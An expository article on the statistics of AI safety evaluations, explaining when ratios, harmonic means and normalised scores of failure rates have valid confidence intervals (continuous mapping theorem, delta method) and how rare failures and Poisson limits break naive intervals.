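# When ratios, harmonic means and normalised safety scores have valid confidence intervals, and how rare failures break them

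## Failure rates, composite metrics and what a confidence interval promises

An AI safety evaluation usually counts harmful outputs. The evaluator gives a model n prompts, collects one output for each, and has a judge (a person, a rule or another language model) mark each output as harmful or harmless. If K outputs are harmful, the obvious estimate of the model's failure rate p, the probability that any one output is harmful, is K/n. Published safety figures often combine two or more such estimates into one number, such as the ratio of two models' failure rates or a score for how well a model balances safety against helpfulness. Such a number is a composite metric, the value of a function g of several estimated rates or counts. Each estimated rate varies by chance, and when failures are rare, this variation can make the composite metric badly behaved.

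### The binomial model

Suppose the prompts are independent draws from one fixed distribution of prompts, and the judge applies one fixed standard. Then each output fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, and K follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The failure count K averages np over many repeated evaluations. This average is the expected failure count, written λ, and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from it) is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. With p = 0.1 and n = 1,000, λ is 100 and the standard deviation is about 9.5, so a rerun on fresh prompts could easily give 93 or 108 failures with no change in the model. If p is 0.001 instead, λ is 1 and about 37% of evaluations record no failures.

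Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this set-up by treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The p in the binomial model is then the failure rate over all the prompts that the evaluator might have drawn. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), calls performance on this wider population "generalized accuracy" and distinguishes it from "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed list of questions in a benchmark. The usual interval around a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the choice of questions is not a source of chance when the list is fixed.

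Ten outputs from each of 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent draws, because a prompt that produces one harmful output will probably produce more. Miller measured the effect of such grouping on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping tripled the estimated uncertainty in the average score.

### Three families of composite metric

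The simplest composite is a **ratio of failure rates**,

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}, \quad \text{estimated by} \quad \frac{K_1/n_1}{K_2/n_2}.$$

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that agents running on the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions designed to derail them. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US reference models, a ratio of 11.75. This ratio is much more sensitive to small changes in the US failure count, its denominator, than in the DeepSeek count. If each percentage came from 100 requests, a number chosen only for illustration, two fewer failures among the US models would raise the ratio to 15.7, and two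 more would lower it to 9.4. Two fewer failures by the DeepSeek model would lower it only to 11.5.

The **harmonic mean** of two rates a and b is

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), for example, scores models by the harmonic mean of a safety rate and a compliance rate, which is 100% minus the rate at which the model refuses requests it should have answered. The harmonic mean is useful here because it is low whenever either rate is low. A model that refuses everything has a safety rate of 100% and a compliance rate of 0%, so its ordinary average is 50% but its harmonic mean is 0%. The F1 score, a standard measure for classifiers, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a detector of harmful outputs, precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful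 outputs that the detector flags.

A **normalised score** places a result x on a scale between two reference scores:

$$\frac{x-b}{r-b}$$

Here b is a baseline and r a better reference, so 0 means no improvement on the baseline and 1 means a match with the reference. The denominator r − b is the reference gap. A well-known example is "performance gap recovered", a metric from research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula and credits it to Burns and colleagues (2023). In it, b is the weak model's performance, r is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels, and x is the strong model's performance after training on the weak labels. In 2026 Anthropic used the metric to compare human researchers with AI agents. Two humans reached 0.23 after seven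 days, and a group of agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

If the baseline is 60%, the reference 80% and the result 75%, the normalised score is 0.75. An error of one percentage point in the result then moves the score by 0.05. If the gap between the baseline and the reference were 2 points instead of 20, the same error would move the score by 0.5.

### Two kinds of convergence

As n grows, K/n closes in on p. The exact statement is **convergence in probability**: for any margin ε above zero, however small,

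$$P\left(\left|K/n - p\right| > \varepsilon\right) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of independent draws converges to the true mean as the number of draws grows. If the true failure rate is p = 0.1, about 62% of evaluations with 100 outputs give an estimate that is off by more than one percentage point. With 1,000 outputs about 27% do, and with 10,000 fewer than one in a thousand do.

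**Convergence in distribution** concerns the whole pattern of chance variation. A sequence of random quantities $X_n$ converges in distribution to X if

$$P(X_n \le t) \to P(X \le t)$$

at every t where the right-hand side does not jump. The exception for jumps looks like a technicality, but jumps occur wherever the limit gives positive probability to a single value, and "no failures at all" is just such a value when failures are rare and K approaches a Poisson distribution.

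For a fixed p strictly between 0 and 1 the limit is much friendlier. The error K/n − p shrinks towards zero, so to see its shape one has to magnify it, and the right magnification is $\sqrt{n}$. By the **central limit theorem**,

$$\sqrt{n}\,(K/n - p) \xrightarrow{d} N(0,\; p(1-p)),$$

where N(0, v) is the normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean zero and variance (squared standard deviation) v. For p = 0.1 and n = 1,000 the bell curve puts K between 82 and 118 in about 95% of evaluations, and the exact binomial formula gives nearly the same answer. Nothing in the theorem fixes how large n must be before the agreement is good.

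### Standard error, interval and coverage

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over repeated evaluations. For a failure rate it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and because p is unknown, evaluators substitute the observed rate K/n. With 100 failures in 1,000 outputs, this gives $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/1000} \approx 0.0095$. A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 ± 1.96 × 0.0095, or 8.1% to 11.9%. This is a naive interval if the evaluator hasn't checked that the normal approximation holds.

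Coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value. If 1,000 teams each ran the same evaluation on fresh prompts, they would get somewhat different intervals, and at 95% coverage about 950 of those would contain p. The 95% describes this long run of intervals, so it doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of lying between 8.1% and 11.9%. Any particular interval either contains p or misses it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this among the common misreadings. It adds that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, a condition people often drop.

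The judge is one of those assumptions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what an imperfect judge does to a measured rate. Let TPR be the share of harmful outputs that the judge marks as harmful, and FPR the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly marks as harmful. The expected measured rate is then

$$\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p).$$

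In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured rates are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge's errors raise the first rate and lower the second.

Rare failures make this worse, because nearly all outputs are harmless and the judge can wrongly flag any of them. If the true failure rate p is 0.001 and the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs but flags 1% of harmless ones, the expected measured rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. Collecting more outputs only narrows the interval around 1.09%. The error also distorts composite metrics such as ratios. A second model with twice the true failure rate would have an expected measured rate of 1.18%, so the ratio between the two would be about 1.08 instead of 2.

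Unrepresentative prompts cause the same kind of problem. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "political activities" prompts in one jailbreaking study and found only one where a compliant answer would clearly violate the provider's policy. Because confidence intervals account only for sampling error, an interval computed on such prompts can be valid for the failure rate on similar prompts but not for the failure rate of interest.

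### Estimates that converge, intervals that miss

Even if outputs are independent, prompts are representative and the judge makes no errors, we still need to ask of any composite metric whether the estimate approaches the true value as n grows, and whether its confidence interval has the stated coverage at the n actually used. Convergence is only weak evidence of correct coverage, as even a single failure rate shows.

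*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) studies the naive 95% interval for a single rate. For any fixed true rate p between 0 and 1, the interval's coverage tends to 95% as the sample size n grows, but it does not rise steadily. At p = 0.005, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at n = 591, then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. It recovers to 94.8% by n = 953, then falls to 85.2% at n = 954.

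Coverage first drops between 591 and 592 outputs. With exactly one failure in 591 outputs, the naive interval has an upper limit of 0.005006, just above the true rate of 0.005. With one failure in 592 outputs, the upper limit is 0.004997, so the interval misses the true rate. About 15% of evaluations of that size record exactly one failure, and all of their intervals start to miss at the same sample size. Coverage moves in jumps because failure counts are whole numbers, and the jumps are large when only a few counts are likely.

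When an evaluation records no failures, the plug-in standard error is zero and the naive interval shrinks to a single point, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. A model with a failure rate of p = 0.0001 produces no failures in about 90% of evaluations with 1,000 outputs. Each of those evaluations gives an interval from 0 to 0, so coverage is below 10%. For any fixed n, the naive interval's coverage falls to zero as p does. Coverage was much higher in the paper's own simulations, where the 95% interval at n = 100 covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. But those simulations drew the true rates uniformly from 0 to 1, and the interval works well over most of that range, whereas safety evaluations tend to involve failure rates near 0.

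Textbooks often advise using the naive interval only when np and n(1 − p) are at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues tested this advice in the limit of large n and found that worst-case coverage is at most 87.5% with a threshold of 5 and 92.6% with a threshold of 10. The advice is also hard to follow because p is unknown.

The central limit theorem applies to averages, but composite metrics such as ratios, harmonic means and normalised scores with an estimated reference gap are non-linear functions of averages. They therefore need two more results. The continuous mapping theorem shows that the composite converges when the underlying rates do, and the delta method gives its standard error. Both results concern limits, so neither guarantees that an interval is accurate at a given sample size. If two models have failure rates of 0.002 and 0.001, the estimated ratio converges to 2 as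 the samples grow. But with 1,000 outputs per model, 37% of evaluations will find no failures in the second model, which makes the denominator zero and leaves no finite ratio to put an interval around.

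## What the continuous mapping theorem and the delta method guarantee

A composite metric converges along with its inputs if the combining function g is continuous at the inputs' true values. Whether the metric also has a usable standard error depends on the slope of g there.

### The continuous mapping theorem

Let $X_n$ be a random quantity that depends on the sample size n. It can be a single estimate or a list of several, such as the failure rates of two models. Let $D_g$ be the set of points where g is discontinuous or undefined. The theorem is

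$$\text{if } X_n \xrightarrow{d} X \text{ and } P(X \in D_g) = 0, \text{ then } g(X_n) \xrightarrow{d} g(X).$$

The continuous mapping theorem allows the function g to have jumps, as long as the probability that the limit X equals a point where g jumps is zero. The theorem also holds for convergence in probability.

Mann and Wald (1943), in *On Stochastic Limit and Order Relationships*, proved the result under the extra condition that $D_g$ is a closed set (one that contains its boundary). Later versions, such as the one in Nobel's *Tools for Extending Weak Convergence* (2023), don't require this. A ratio x/y satisfies the extra condition anyway, because its discontinuities form the line y = 0, which is closed.

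*What’s the right proof of the Continuous Mapping Theorem?* (2015) reports a remark by David Pollard that "almost-everywhere-continuous mapping theorem" would be a better name. Applications need the discontinuities, and they are also the only thing that makes the proof hard. The post compares three proofs. The one that is easiest to picture works by simulation:

1. Draw one random number U, uniformly between 0 and 1. Let $X_n^*$ be the matching percentile of $X_n$ (the median if U = 0.5, and so on), and let $X^*$ be the same percentile of X. Then $X_n^*$ has exactly the distribution of $X_n$, and $X^*$ has that of X.
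2. Because the distribution of $X_n$ approaches that of X, the percentiles do too. For every U outside a set of probability zero, $X_n^*$ converges to $X^*$ as an ordinary sequence of numbers.
3. With probability one, $X^*$ is a point where g is continuous. At such a point $g(X_n^*)$ converges to $g(X^*)$, by the definition of continuity.
4. Convergence with probability one implies convergence in distribution. Since $g(X_n^*)$ has the same distribution as $g(X_n)$, and $g(X^*)$ the same as $g(X)$, the theorem follows.

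Only step 3 uses the condition on $D_g$. With several inputs, a more general theorem has to replace the percentiles in the first two steps, but the rest of the proof stays the same. Mann and Wald gave a harder proof, in which they covered all the discontinuities with a finite number of open intervals whose total probability could be as small as they liked, and then worked outside those intervals.

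When a function has several inputs, they must converge jointly, which means that their joint distribution must converge and not just the distribution of each input. Nobel's counterexample takes a standard normal Z and sets $X_n$ equal to Z for every n, and $Y_n$ equal to Z when n is even and −Z when n is odd. $X_n$ and $Y_n$ each have a standard normal distribution for every n, but their sum alternates between 2Z and 0, so it doesn't converge. This problem arises only with convergence in distribution, because inputs that each converge in probability also converge jointly, as StatLect's *Continuous Mapping theorem* notes. Independent inputs that each converge in distribution also converge jointly, so an evaluator who tests two models on separate samples doesn't need to check this condition.

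### What happens when the limit sits on a jump

The deterministic sequence $X_n = 1/n$ converges to 0. If g(x) is 1 for x above 0 and 0 otherwise, then $g(X_n) = 1$ for all n but g(0) = 0, so $g(X_n)$ does not converge to g(0). The function's only jump is at 0, where the limit lies with probability one.

If $X_n$ instead converges to a standard normal distribution, the theorem applies to the same function, because the jump at 0 has probability zero under the limit. In the limit, $g(X_n)$ equals 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, as $g(X)$ does. The theorem applies to this function unless the limit distribution has an atom at the jump, meaning that it gives that single value positive probability.

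A pass mark is a discontinuous function of the measured failure rate. Suppose a developer releases a model only if the measured rate is at most 1%, and the true rate is exactly 1%. The measured rate converges to 1%, which is a pass. But with 1,000 outputs, only about 58% of evaluations pass the model, and that share tends to 50% as the number of outputs grows, so more data never settles the verdict. A true rate exactly on the threshold is unlikely, but a rate near it causes a milder form of the problem. If the true rate is 0.9%, about 29% of evaluations with 1,000 outputs fail the model, compared with fewer than one in a thousand with 100,000 outputs.

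### For a consistent estimate, continuity at one point is enough

A consistent estimate converges in probability to the true value. Because this limit is a constant, it lies in $D_g$ with probability zero if $g$ is continuous at the true value and probability one otherwise. The theorem's condition therefore holds exactly when $g$ is continuous at the true value, even if $g$ is discontinuous elsewhere.

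By the continuous mapping theorem, the estimated ratio of two failure rates is consistent whenever the denominator rate $p_2$ is above zero. A harmonic mean of two rates is consistent whenever at least one of them is above zero, and a normalised score is consistent whenever the true reference gap is not zero. Real models nearly always meet these conditions, but consistency does not guarantee a usable estimate at a given sample size. The ratio is consistent both when $p_2 = 0.2$ and when $p_2 = 0.000001$, even if the sample used is likely to give a zero denominator.

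Consistency doesn't give an interval either, because an interval needs a spread and the limit of the estimated ratio is a single number. As with a single rate, we can get a limit with spread by multiplying the error by $\sqrt{n}$. The continuous mapping theorem doesn't apply directly here, because it covers one fixed function of $X_n$, while the scaled error of the composite, $\sqrt{n}\,(g(\hat{p}) - g(p))$, is a different function of $\sqrt{n}\,(\hat{p} - p)$ for every n. We first have to replace g with something simpler.

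### The delta method

The simpler thing is a straight line. Write θ for the true value and $T_n$ for its estimate, and suppose that

$$\sqrt{n}\,(T_n - \theta) \xrightarrow{d} N(0, \sigma^2).$$

For a failure rate, θ is p, $T_n$ is K/n and σ² is p(1 − p). If g is differentiable at θ with slope g′(θ), then by the definition of a derivative

$$g(T_n) = g(\theta) + g'(\theta)(T_n - \theta) + r(T_n - \theta)\,(T_n - \theta),$$

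where r(h) shrinks to 0 as h does. Subtracting g(θ) and multiplying by $\sqrt{n}$ gives

$$\sqrt{n}\,(g(T_n) - g(\theta)) = g'(\theta)\,\sqrt{n}\,(T_n - \theta) + r(T_n - \theta)\,\sqrt{n}\,(T_n - \theta).$$

The first term on the right is a constant times something approximately normal. In the second term, $T_n - \theta$ converges to 0 and r is continuous there, so the continuous mapping theorem shows that $r(T_n - \theta)$ converges to 0. To put the pieces together one needs **Slutsky's theorem**. If $X_n$ converges in distribution to X and $Y_n$ converges to a constant c, then

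$$X_n + Y_n \xrightarrow{d} X + c, \qquad X_n Y_n \xrightarrow{d} cX, \qquad X_n / Y_n \xrightarrow{d} X/c \;\; (c \neq 0).$$

This is the continuous mapping theorem again, applied to sums, products and quotients. The constant limit of $Y_n$ guarantees the joint convergence that Nobel's alternating example lacks. By Slutsky's theorem the remainder term vanishes, and

$$\sqrt{n}\,(g(T_n) - g(\theta)) \xrightarrow{d} N\!\left(0,\; g'(\theta)^2 \sigma^2\right).$$

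The standard error of g(T_n) is about |g′(θ)|σ/√n, which is the standard error of T_n times the absolute slope of g at θ. For example, the slope of log p is 1/p, which is 10 at p = 0.1, so a standard error of 0.0095 for the estimate of p becomes 0.095 for its logarithm.

The evaluator knows neither θ nor σ, so the interval has to use estimates of both. Slutsky's theorem also justifies this. If g′ is continuous at θ, the ratio of the estimated standard error to the true one converges to 1, so the error of the composite divided by its estimated standard error still converges to a standard normal distribution. The coverage of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors then tends to 95%. Nobel states the delta method for any g that is differentiable at θ, while Breheny (2025) requires a continuous derivative in a neighbourhood of θ. Nobel's weaker condition is enough for the normal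 limit, but the plug-in standard error also needs some continuity of the derivative.

Breheny also notes that the conditions for the expansion only have to hold with probability tending to 1. The logarithm of K/n is undefined when K = 0, but for a fixed p above zero the probability of that outcome, $(1-p)^n$, tends to zero, so the theorem still applies. It applies equally at p = 0.1 and p = 0.001, even though at n = 1,000 the probability that K = 0 is about $10^{-46}$ in the first case and 37% in the second.

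### Zero slopes and inputs that are not normal

Dividing by the standard error fails if the slope g′(θ) is zero. This happens with the squared difference between two models' failure rates, $(p_1 - p_2)^2$, when the two rates are equal, because the square function has slope zero at zero. The delta method still holds, but its normal limit has variance zero, so it can't provide a confidence interval. Multiplying by n instead of $\sqrt{n}$ gives a useful limit, but that limit isn't normal. Nobel shows that if an average has true mean zero, n times its square converges to a multiple of a squared standard normal variable.

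Let d be the estimated difference and s its standard error. The delta method gives d² a standard error of 2|d|s, so the naive 95% interval for the squared difference contains zero whenever |d| is below 3.92s. When the two rates are equal, that happens in 99.99% of evaluations, and the interval is much wider than it needs to be. When the true difference equals one standard error, coverage is only 88% if d is normal, even though the slope is no longer zero. Bad behaviour at one point of g therefore also makes the interval unreliable for true values near that point. The range of affected values shrinks as n grows but never disappears.

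Rare failures can break the condition that the inputs have a normal limit. Nobel's formal version allows any limit distribution V for the magnified error, and the composite then has the limit g′(θ)V. Only the 1.96 depends on V being normal. But the straight-line argument still needs $T_n$ to converge to θ, so that g is nearly straight over the range where the estimate falls. For a ratio or a logarithm, this depends on the size of the error relative to the rate. The standard deviation of K divided by its mean λ is roughly $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is 10% at an expected failure count of 100 and 100% at an expected failure count of 1. If λ stays near 1 as n grows, this relative error does not shrink.

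### A well-behaved ratio

Suppose one model produces 100 harmful outputs in 1,000 and a second produces 200 in 1,000, on separate samples. The estimated ratio is 0.50. Statisticians usually compute its interval on the log scale, where the ratio becomes a difference:

$$\log \frac{\hat{p}_1}{\hat{p}_2} = \log \hat{p}_1 - \log \hat{p}_2.$$

The logarithm has slope 1/p, so the variance of log(K/n) is approximately

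$$\frac{1}{p^2} \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{1-p}{np}, \quad \text{estimated by} \quad \frac{1}{K} - \frac{1}{n}.$$

For independent samples the variances add, and the standard error of the log ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K_1} - \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{K_2} - \frac{1}{n_2}} = \sqrt{0.010 - 0.001 + 0.005 - 0.001} \approx 0.114.$$

The logarithm of 0.50 is −0.693. Subtracting and adding 1.96 × 0.114 gives −0.917 and −0.470, and exponentiating these gives a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.63.

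The standard error here depends mainly on the two failure counts, especially the smaller one, and hardly at all on the sample sizes. If the evaluator collected ten times as many outputs from the second model and got ten times as many failures, the standard error would fall only from 0.114 to about 0.097.

One could also apply the delta method directly to the ratio, which gives a standard error of 0.50 × 0.114 = 0.057 and an interval of 0.39 to 0.61. This interval has the same guarantee for large n as the log-scale one, but it depends on which quantity is in the denominator. The inverted ratio is 2.0, and its direct interval is 1.55 to 2.45. Taking reciprocals gives 0.41 to 0.64, which differs from the original interval although the data are the same. Log-scale intervals always agree, because inverting the ratio only changes the sign of its logarithm.

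The straight line approximates the logarithm well at these counts. For p = 0.1, the central 95% range of failure counts runs from 82 to 118. At 82, log(K/100) is −0.198 and the line gives −0.180. At 118, the values are 0.166 and 0.180. The approximation is worse when the expected failure count is 4, where K lies between 1 and 8 in about 96% of evaluations. At K = 1, the logarithm of K/4 is −1.39 and the line gives −0.75. At K = 0, the logarithm has no finite value.

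*KBF* (2026), a method for auditing language-model APIs, has the same requirement for a different ratio. It applies the delta method to a ratio of two averages, $\bar{d}/\bar{g}$, taken over batches of requests. The standard error comes from the scatter of $d_b - \tilde{\pi} g_b$ across the batches, where $\tilde{\pi}$ is the estimated ratio, divided by $\bar{g}$. *KBF* lists as conditions independent batches, stable reference means and a $\bar{g}$ "sufficiently separated from zero". For a ratio of failure rates, separation from zero means a large expected failure count in the denominator, which a large sample alone doesn't guarantee.

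### Estimates from the same prompts

Evaluators often run both models on the same prompts, and then the variances no longer simply add. For a composite g of two estimates, with slopes $g_1$ and $g_2$ in its two inputs, the delta method gives

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx g_1^2\,\text{SE}_1^2 + g_2^2\,\text{SE}_2^2 + 2\,g_1 g_2\,\text{Cov}.$$

Cov is the covariance of the two estimates, which is positive if they tend to err in the same direction. For a log ratio the slopes have opposite signs, so a positive covariance makes the standard error smaller. Suppose both models in the example above answered the same 1,000 prompts, and the second model failed on every prompt where the first did. The standard error of the log ratio would drop from 0.114 to 0.071, and the interval would narrow to about 0.44 to 0.57.

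When a composite rises with both inputs, ignoring a positive correlation between their estimates makes the interval too narrow. In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) multiplied the scores of two models evaluated on the same 300 test rows. The scores were 0.913 and 0.906, with a correlation of 0.71 between their estimates, and the product was 0.827. The interval that included the covariance ran from 0.787 to 0.867. Treating the scores as independent gave 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. A developer who needed to show a score above 0.79 would pass using the narrower interval, but the wider one contains 0.79, so the result would be inconclusive.

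The same authors checked coverage in simulations where they knew the true score. They used the bootstrap, which recomputes a score on many random resamples of the data and takes the spread as its uncertainty. Coverage stayed between 94.1% and 97.1% when they resampled all the component metrics together. It ranged from 80.2% to 99.8%, depending on the correlations, when they resampled each metric separately as if the metrics were independent.

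### Four cases

What the two theorems give depends on how g behaves where the inputs have their limit.

| Case | Continuous mapping theorem | Delta method |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth: g has a continuous, non-zero derivative at the true value | The estimate is consistent | A normal limit and a standard error; coverage tends to 95% |
| Kink: g is continuous at the true value but not differentiable | The estimate is consistent | No standard error; an extended version gives a limit that is usually not normal |
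| Jump without an atom: g is discontinuous, but the limit of the inputs lands there with probability zero | A limit distribution for the composite | Nothing |
| Jump at an atom: g is discontinuous at a value that the limit takes with positive probability | Nothing | Nothing |

The ratio is a smooth function near counts such as 100 and 200 failures. Kinks typically come from taking a maximum or a minimum, as when a developer reports the failure rate in the worst of several harm categories. If one category is clearly the worst, the maximum is that category's rate and the delta method works. If two are tied for worst, the maximum has no single slope, because it equals whichever estimate is higher. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (Fang and Santos, 2014) builds on earlier extensions of the delta method that need only a slope in each direction. For two tied rates, the magnified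 error of the maximum converges to the larger of two normal variables, which is not normal and has a mean above zero.

Coverage gets worse as more categories tie. Suppose ten harm categories have the same true failure rate, each with its own large independent sample, and the evaluator reports the highest estimate plus or minus 1.96 of its standard errors. The interval lies entirely above the true rate if any of the ten estimates exceeds that rate by more than 1.96 standard errors. Coverage is therefore about 0.975 to the tenth power, or 78%. The highest estimate is still consistent, by the continuous mapping theorem.

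Fang and Santos prove that the standard bootstrap fails in such cases. If the inputs have a normal limit, it is consistent for g exactly when g is fully differentiable at the true value. They instead estimate the directional slopes separately and combine them with bootstrap draws of the inputs. For a maximum, one way to do this is to decide first which categories are close enough to the top to count as tied. Sokolov and colleagues met this problem with a compliance score equal to the lowest of its components. When they made the accuracy and robustness components tie, the bootstrap interval was 27% narrower than the delta-method interval for one model and 23% narrower for another. Neither interval has guaranteed coverage at a tie, so they advise looking at the components' own intervals.

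Mann and Wald showed that the continuous mapping theorem still holds for a function with jumps, provided the limiting variable lands on a jump with probability zero. Their example is a ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variances. The ratio is discontinuous wherever the denominator is 0, but a normal variable equals 0 with probability zero. The limit is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance.

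An evaluator could meet this limit when comparing two safety interventions, each with its own control group, by taking the ratio of their reductions in failure rate. Suppose neither intervention has any effect, and all four groups have the same true failure rate and sample size. The $\sqrt{n}$ factors in the numerator and denominator cancel, and the estimated ratio converges to a Cauchy distribution whose middle 95% runs from −12.7 to 12.7. Larger samples don't narrow this range, although they reduce the probability that the denominator is exactly zero, which is about 3% at p = 0.1 with 1,000 outputs per group and tends towards zero. The estimate has a limit distribution, but the true ratio is 0/0, so there is no true value for a confidence interval to contain.

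A ratio can be discontinuous at a point that has positive probability in the limit when its denominator is a failure count that stays small. If the second model's expected failure count remains at 1 while the sample grows, the probability of a zero count tends to 37% instead of 0, so the ratio fails the continuous mapping theorem's condition. The ratio may still have a limiting distribution. Because failure counts are whole numbers, one can find the limiting probability of each pair of counts and calculate its ratio. But 37% of that distribution comes from pairs with a zero denominator, for which the ratio has no finite value.

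## How rare failures change the limit distribution

Suppose a model's failure rate p is 0.002 and an evaluator collects n = 1,000 outputs, so the expected failure count λ is 2. A limit theorem that holds p fixed and lets n grow describes what happens as λ rises to 20 at 10,000 outputs and 200 at 100,000. The normal approximation becomes accurate as λ grows, which doesn't help an evaluator who stops at λ = 2. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the failure count K puts about 8% of its probability below zero and none on exactly zero, while the binomial probability of zero failures is 13.5%.

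A better approximation comes from a sequence in which the failure probability p shrinks as n grows. For example, p could be 0.002 with 1,000 outputs, 0.0002 with 10,000 and 0.00002 with 100,000, so that the expected failure count is always 2. The sequence is only a device for deriving an approximation, since a real model's failure rate doesn't depend on how many outputs are sampled. Any sequence will do if it includes the actual evaluation's n and p and keeps the features that matter there, such as the low expected failure count. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, use such sequences to study ratios with small denominators. They add that the device sometimes matches practice, because researchers with more data may look at narrower subgroups, each a smaller share of the whole.

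### Three regimes

What happens to K depends on the product np.

If np grows without limit, K is still approximately normal, even when p tends to zero:

$$\frac{K - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}} \xrightarrow{d} N(0, 1).$$

With $p = 1/\sqrt{n}$, for example, λ is 100 at 10,000 outputs and 1,000 at a million. The relative standard error of K/n is still about $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so it depends on the expected failure count and hardly at all on n. The same holds for more complex models of rare events. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that the error in a fitted logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an event from measured features, shrinks as one over the square root of the number of events, not the number of observations. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the result to non-linear models.

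If np instead settles at a fixed λ above zero, the evaluation is in the rare-failure regime and K converges to a Poisson distribution. To see why, put p = λ/n in the binomial formula and regroup the factors:

$$P(K=k) = \frac{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}{n^k} \cdot \frac{\lambda^k}{k!} \cdot \left(1-\frac{\lambda}{n}\right)^{n} \cdot \left(1-\frac{\lambda}{n}\right)^{-k}.$$

For any fixed k, the first and last factors tend to 1 and the third tends to $e^{-\lambda}$, so

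$$P(K=k) \to e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

At λ = 2 and n = 1,000, the binomial probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 failures are 13.51%, 27.07% and 27.09%. The Poisson values are 13.53%, 27.07% and 27.07%. Le Cam's theorem bounds the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions by twice the sum of the squared failure probabilities, which is 0.008 here. The theorem allows outputs to have different failure probabilities, so it also covers a fixed list of prompts of unequal difficulty, as long as the outputs are independent and no single probability is large.

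The Poisson limit puts probability $e^{-\lambda}$ on zero. This probability doesn't shrink as the number of outputs grows if p falls in proportion, and it limits the coverage of the naive interval. At λ = 2, that interval misses the true rate whenever K is 0 or at least 8, so its coverage is about 86%, whether there are a thousand outputs or a hundred million.

If np tends to zero, the probability of seeing no failures tends to 1. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) reports an example from an experiment on how language models explain errors. Three small open-weight models repeated a task in which Mao made a tool call fail at eight set rates, from 0.2 down to 0.0001. At the three lowest rates, random sampling produced no failures in any of the 90 experimental cells, even though Mao had set the rates above zero. Mao had to build a second version of the experiment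 that guaranteed a failure.

| Regime | Limit of the failure count | Chance of no failures | Relative standard error of K/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| np → ∞ | Normal, after centring and rescaling | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |
| np → λ | Poisson with mean λ | Tends to $e^{-\lambda}$ | Stays near $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ |
| np → 0 | Zero | Tends to 1 | Grows without limit |

The three regimes are approximations. A single evaluation has one n and one p, so it doesn't belong to any of them by itself, but its expected failure count determines which is closest.

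### The chance of a clean result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the chance that a model with a nonzero failure rate p passes an evaluation without a single failure. At p = 0.001, the chance is 73.1% with the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark and 59.4% with the 520 prompts of AdvBench, another widely used harmful-request benchmark. Getting it below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts at that rate, but only 299 at p = 0.01. The expected number of failures is about 3 in both cases, because $e^{-3}$ is about 5%. Kaur also gives a 36.8% chance of no failures for both 10,000 prompts at p = 0.0001 and 100,000 prompts at p = 0.00001, two rare-failure cases in which the expected number of failures is 1.

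Observing no failures is weak evidence about the failure rate when λ, the expected number of failures, is small. Kaur compares failure rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. With 520 prompts, the expected counts are 0.52 and 0.26, so observing no failures is roughly $e^{-(0.52-0.26)} \approx 0.77$ times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. This ratio depends only on the two expected counts and tends to 1 as they shrink. At 1, the result would carry no information about which rate is correct.

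Rare failures are a bigger problem for a ratio, because both of its failure counts can be zero. If two models have failure rates of 0.002 and 0.001 and each answers its own sample of 313 prompts, there is a 39% chance that neither model fails, which makes the estimated ratio 0/0.

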